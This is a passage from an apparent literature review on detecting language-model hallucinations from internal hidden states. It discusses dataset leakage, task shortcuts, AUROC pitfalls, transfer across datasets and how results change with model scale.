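Subtraction therefore gives a linear classifier no information that it couldn't get from the same layers side by side, and can only remove what the layers have in common. The only new information in DRIFT is in the cosines and lengths, which make up twelve of its 49,164 numbers. DRIFT-concat scored higher than DRIFT on TruthfulQA for all twelve models, and on HaluBench for eight, with one tie. If the size of the change between layers were a strong sign of error, the cosines and lengths should have given DRIFT an advantage.

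This is evidence against measuring change between layers when a plain probe is available, but the test is imperfect. A classifier that receives thousands of hidden-state values may give almost no weight to a few extra numbers, as Kirin found with the model Ouro. Reversing HalluShift's scores on HaluBench also raises its AUROC from 0.31 to 0.69, so the angle between layers carries some information there. If HalluShift counts a large angle as a warning, the reversal would mean that hidden states turned less for wrong answers. Ding and colleagues also found less movement in wrong answers, although they measured distance instead of angle.

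In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also found little benefit from complicated probes. On three models of about seven billion parameters, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Nearly all the signal lay in one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of correct and hallucinated examples, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. However, they used paired examples, and a consistent difference in writing style could also produce such a shift.

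### How clean the remaining datasets are

The success on HaluBench may come from a leak. Namjoo and colleagues report that 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come word for word from HaluEval's question-answering part. On those examples, the six text features have an AUROC of 0.971. If the 500 examples in PARALLAX are a representative sample, about two-thirds of them come from HaluEval, and the scores of 0.91 may largely reflect answer length. The paper's own text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a figure in the same paper shows about 0.50.

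The transfer tests fit this explanation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 combinations had an AUROC above 0.60, and by far the highest (0.725) came from training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench.

The results on TruthfulQA aren't much more reassuring. The three probes averaged 0.669, 0.706 and 0.718 over the twelve models, and the six text features scored 0.715 on a slightly smaller version of the dataset. A few individual results are clearly better, such as SAPLMA's 0.874 with Qwen2.5-72B.

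According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table gives activation variance a score of 0.78. The paper doesn't explain the contradiction. If the table is right, an instability measure did best on that dataset, since activation variance measures how much hidden states differ across ten sampled answers.

The same measure scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, meaning wrong answers had lower variance than correct ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that a model would repeat confidently and with little variation, which fits the idea that firmly learned errors are stable. However, the measure feeds a trained classifier, which should have learned from the training data that low variance indicated a wrong answer. The dataset also supplied the wrong answers, so there is no evidence that the model believed these myths.

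### Training on one dataset and testing on another

RAGTruth contains responses meant to rely only on a given source, with human labels for unsupported statements. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

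They therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP, then the leading method. ReDeEP combines the model's attention to the source with how much the feed-forward blocks change its hidden states, so it partly measures change within the model. Within single tasks, ReDeEP did much worse, and for business descriptions it fell below chance. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the last layer, so any detector trained on the whole dataset could use the same shortcut.

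The researchers then trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on the model's own answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, single tasks | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.395–0.636 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.548–0.596 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.638–0.690 | 0.514 |
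| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.523–0.682 | 0.503 |

A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself reached 0.686, so the hidden states contained a usable signal for that dataset that the classifier trained on RAGTruth failed to detect. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth also gave results near chance.

The AUROCs reported for logistic regression and random forests may be too low. Many match the average recall of the two classes, which is what an AUROC becomes when calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of risk scores. If all the scores rise above the threshold on a new dataset, the classifier flags every answer and its AUROC calculated this way is 0.5, even if the scores still rank the answers well. SAPLMA's AUROC seems to have been calculated from risk scores, because it was 0.552 on SQuAD even though SAPLMA flagged every answer. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence that the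 ranking didn't transfer.

Methods without a trained classifier can also fail this way, because researchers still have to choose their settings. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B on the Dolly dataset. It scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The same risk applies to instability measures whose best layer or direction varies between datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another, comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and checking that it handles negated sentences correctly. They cite earlier work in which negating the statements reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

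### Studies that found transfer

*Grounding Probes* reports much better results on RAGTruth. Its plain probe uses the hidden states of an "observer", a separate model that reads the source, the question and another model's finished response. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC over all tasks ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. The best observer also scored between 0.838 and 0.880 within single tasks, so the shortcut found by Dubanowska and colleagues can't explain its success.

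Several choices may explain why this probe succeeded where others failed. It learned from 15,090 responses, whereas the RAGTruth sample in PARALLAX had only 500 in total. It averaged the hidden states over the whole response, which worked better than SAPLMA's approach of reading a single token near the end. It also compressed the hidden states to 512 numbers. Without compression, and with default settings, the probe nearly memorised its training data and its AUROC on new responses fell to between 0.786 and 0.851.

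The labels in PARALLAX may also be a problem. RAGTruth's human labels apply to responses from six older models, none of which Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. If their twelve models wrote new responses, as the paper's description implies, the labels would not apply to those responses, and every detector would score near chance.

The observer's probe transferred well to responses from a model that was missing from its training data. When the researchers left out one of the six models and also kept the test prompts out of training, the average AUROC changed by only −0.003. They then applied the probe to HaluEval without retraining it:

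| Part of HaluEval | AUROC, range over four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarisation | 0.643–0.704 |

The strongest result is for question answering in HaluEval, where wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Longer responses were also more likely to contain errors in RAGTruth, so the probe could have learned this cue there and used it on HaluEval. Length explained little of the probe's success on RAGTruth, since comparing only responses of similar length lowered the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. The paper reports no such check for HaluEval.

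This transfer is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence for the instability hypothesis. The observer didn't write the response, so its hidden states can show whether the text fits the source but not whether the original model's computation was unstable.

Two other studies disagree about whether the activity of particular neurons predicts hallucinations on new questions. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found positive transfer between all pairs of three question-answering datasets. A classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.702 for a classifier trained on Natural Questions itself. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a large drop in every model it tested, from an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. The studies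 could both be right if the neurons predict hallucinations across collections of similar factual questions but not across more distant subjects.

Comparisons across datasets or models need a measure that doesn't depend on how common errors are. *HalluScan* (2026) used F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right. Thresholds set on domains with many hallucinations scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 2.5% of answers were hallucinations. Flagging every commonsense answer would have scored about 0.05, so the low F1 there is weak evidence about whether the detector's ranking transferred.

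The keyword-removal experiment of Tong and colleagues is still the best evidence that instability measures transfer, because the changes they measured held up better on new subjects than raw hidden states did.

### Which models researchers have tested

The largest model in PARALLAX, Qwen2.5-72B, is about the same size as the largest model Wang and colleagues used to test Chain-of-Embedding. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran only three probes and one text-based method on Qwen2.5-72B, so their results for EigenScore, HalluShift and activation variance come only from Llama-3.3-70B. They loaded the models with 4-bit weights, which may also affect the hidden states. Dubanowska and colleagues studied smaller models, from Phi-3.5 Mini to Llama-2-13B.

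On TruthfulQA, the SAPLMA detector worked much better on the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.874 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.634 for Gemma-3-4b. On HaluBench, its AUROC was about the same for both, at 0.885 and 0.895. Results from small models may therefore not predict how well a detector works on large ones.

Evidence about proprietary models is mostly indirect. The best observer in *Grounding Probes* detected unsupported content in GPT-4's responses with an AUROC of 0.811, but it read only the text of those responses. Anthropic's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace the causes of a few answers, but they did not test a detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they did not test proprietary models, base models or languages other than English.

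These results don't show how instability measures behave in open models above 72 billion parameters or in closed frontier models. Outside researchers can't read a closed model's hidden states, so its developer would have to run the test or give them access. The mix of errors may also change with scale. A model that has learned more facts should guess less often, so firmly learned mistakes, which have been the hardest to detect from internal signals, could make up a larger share of its remaining errors.
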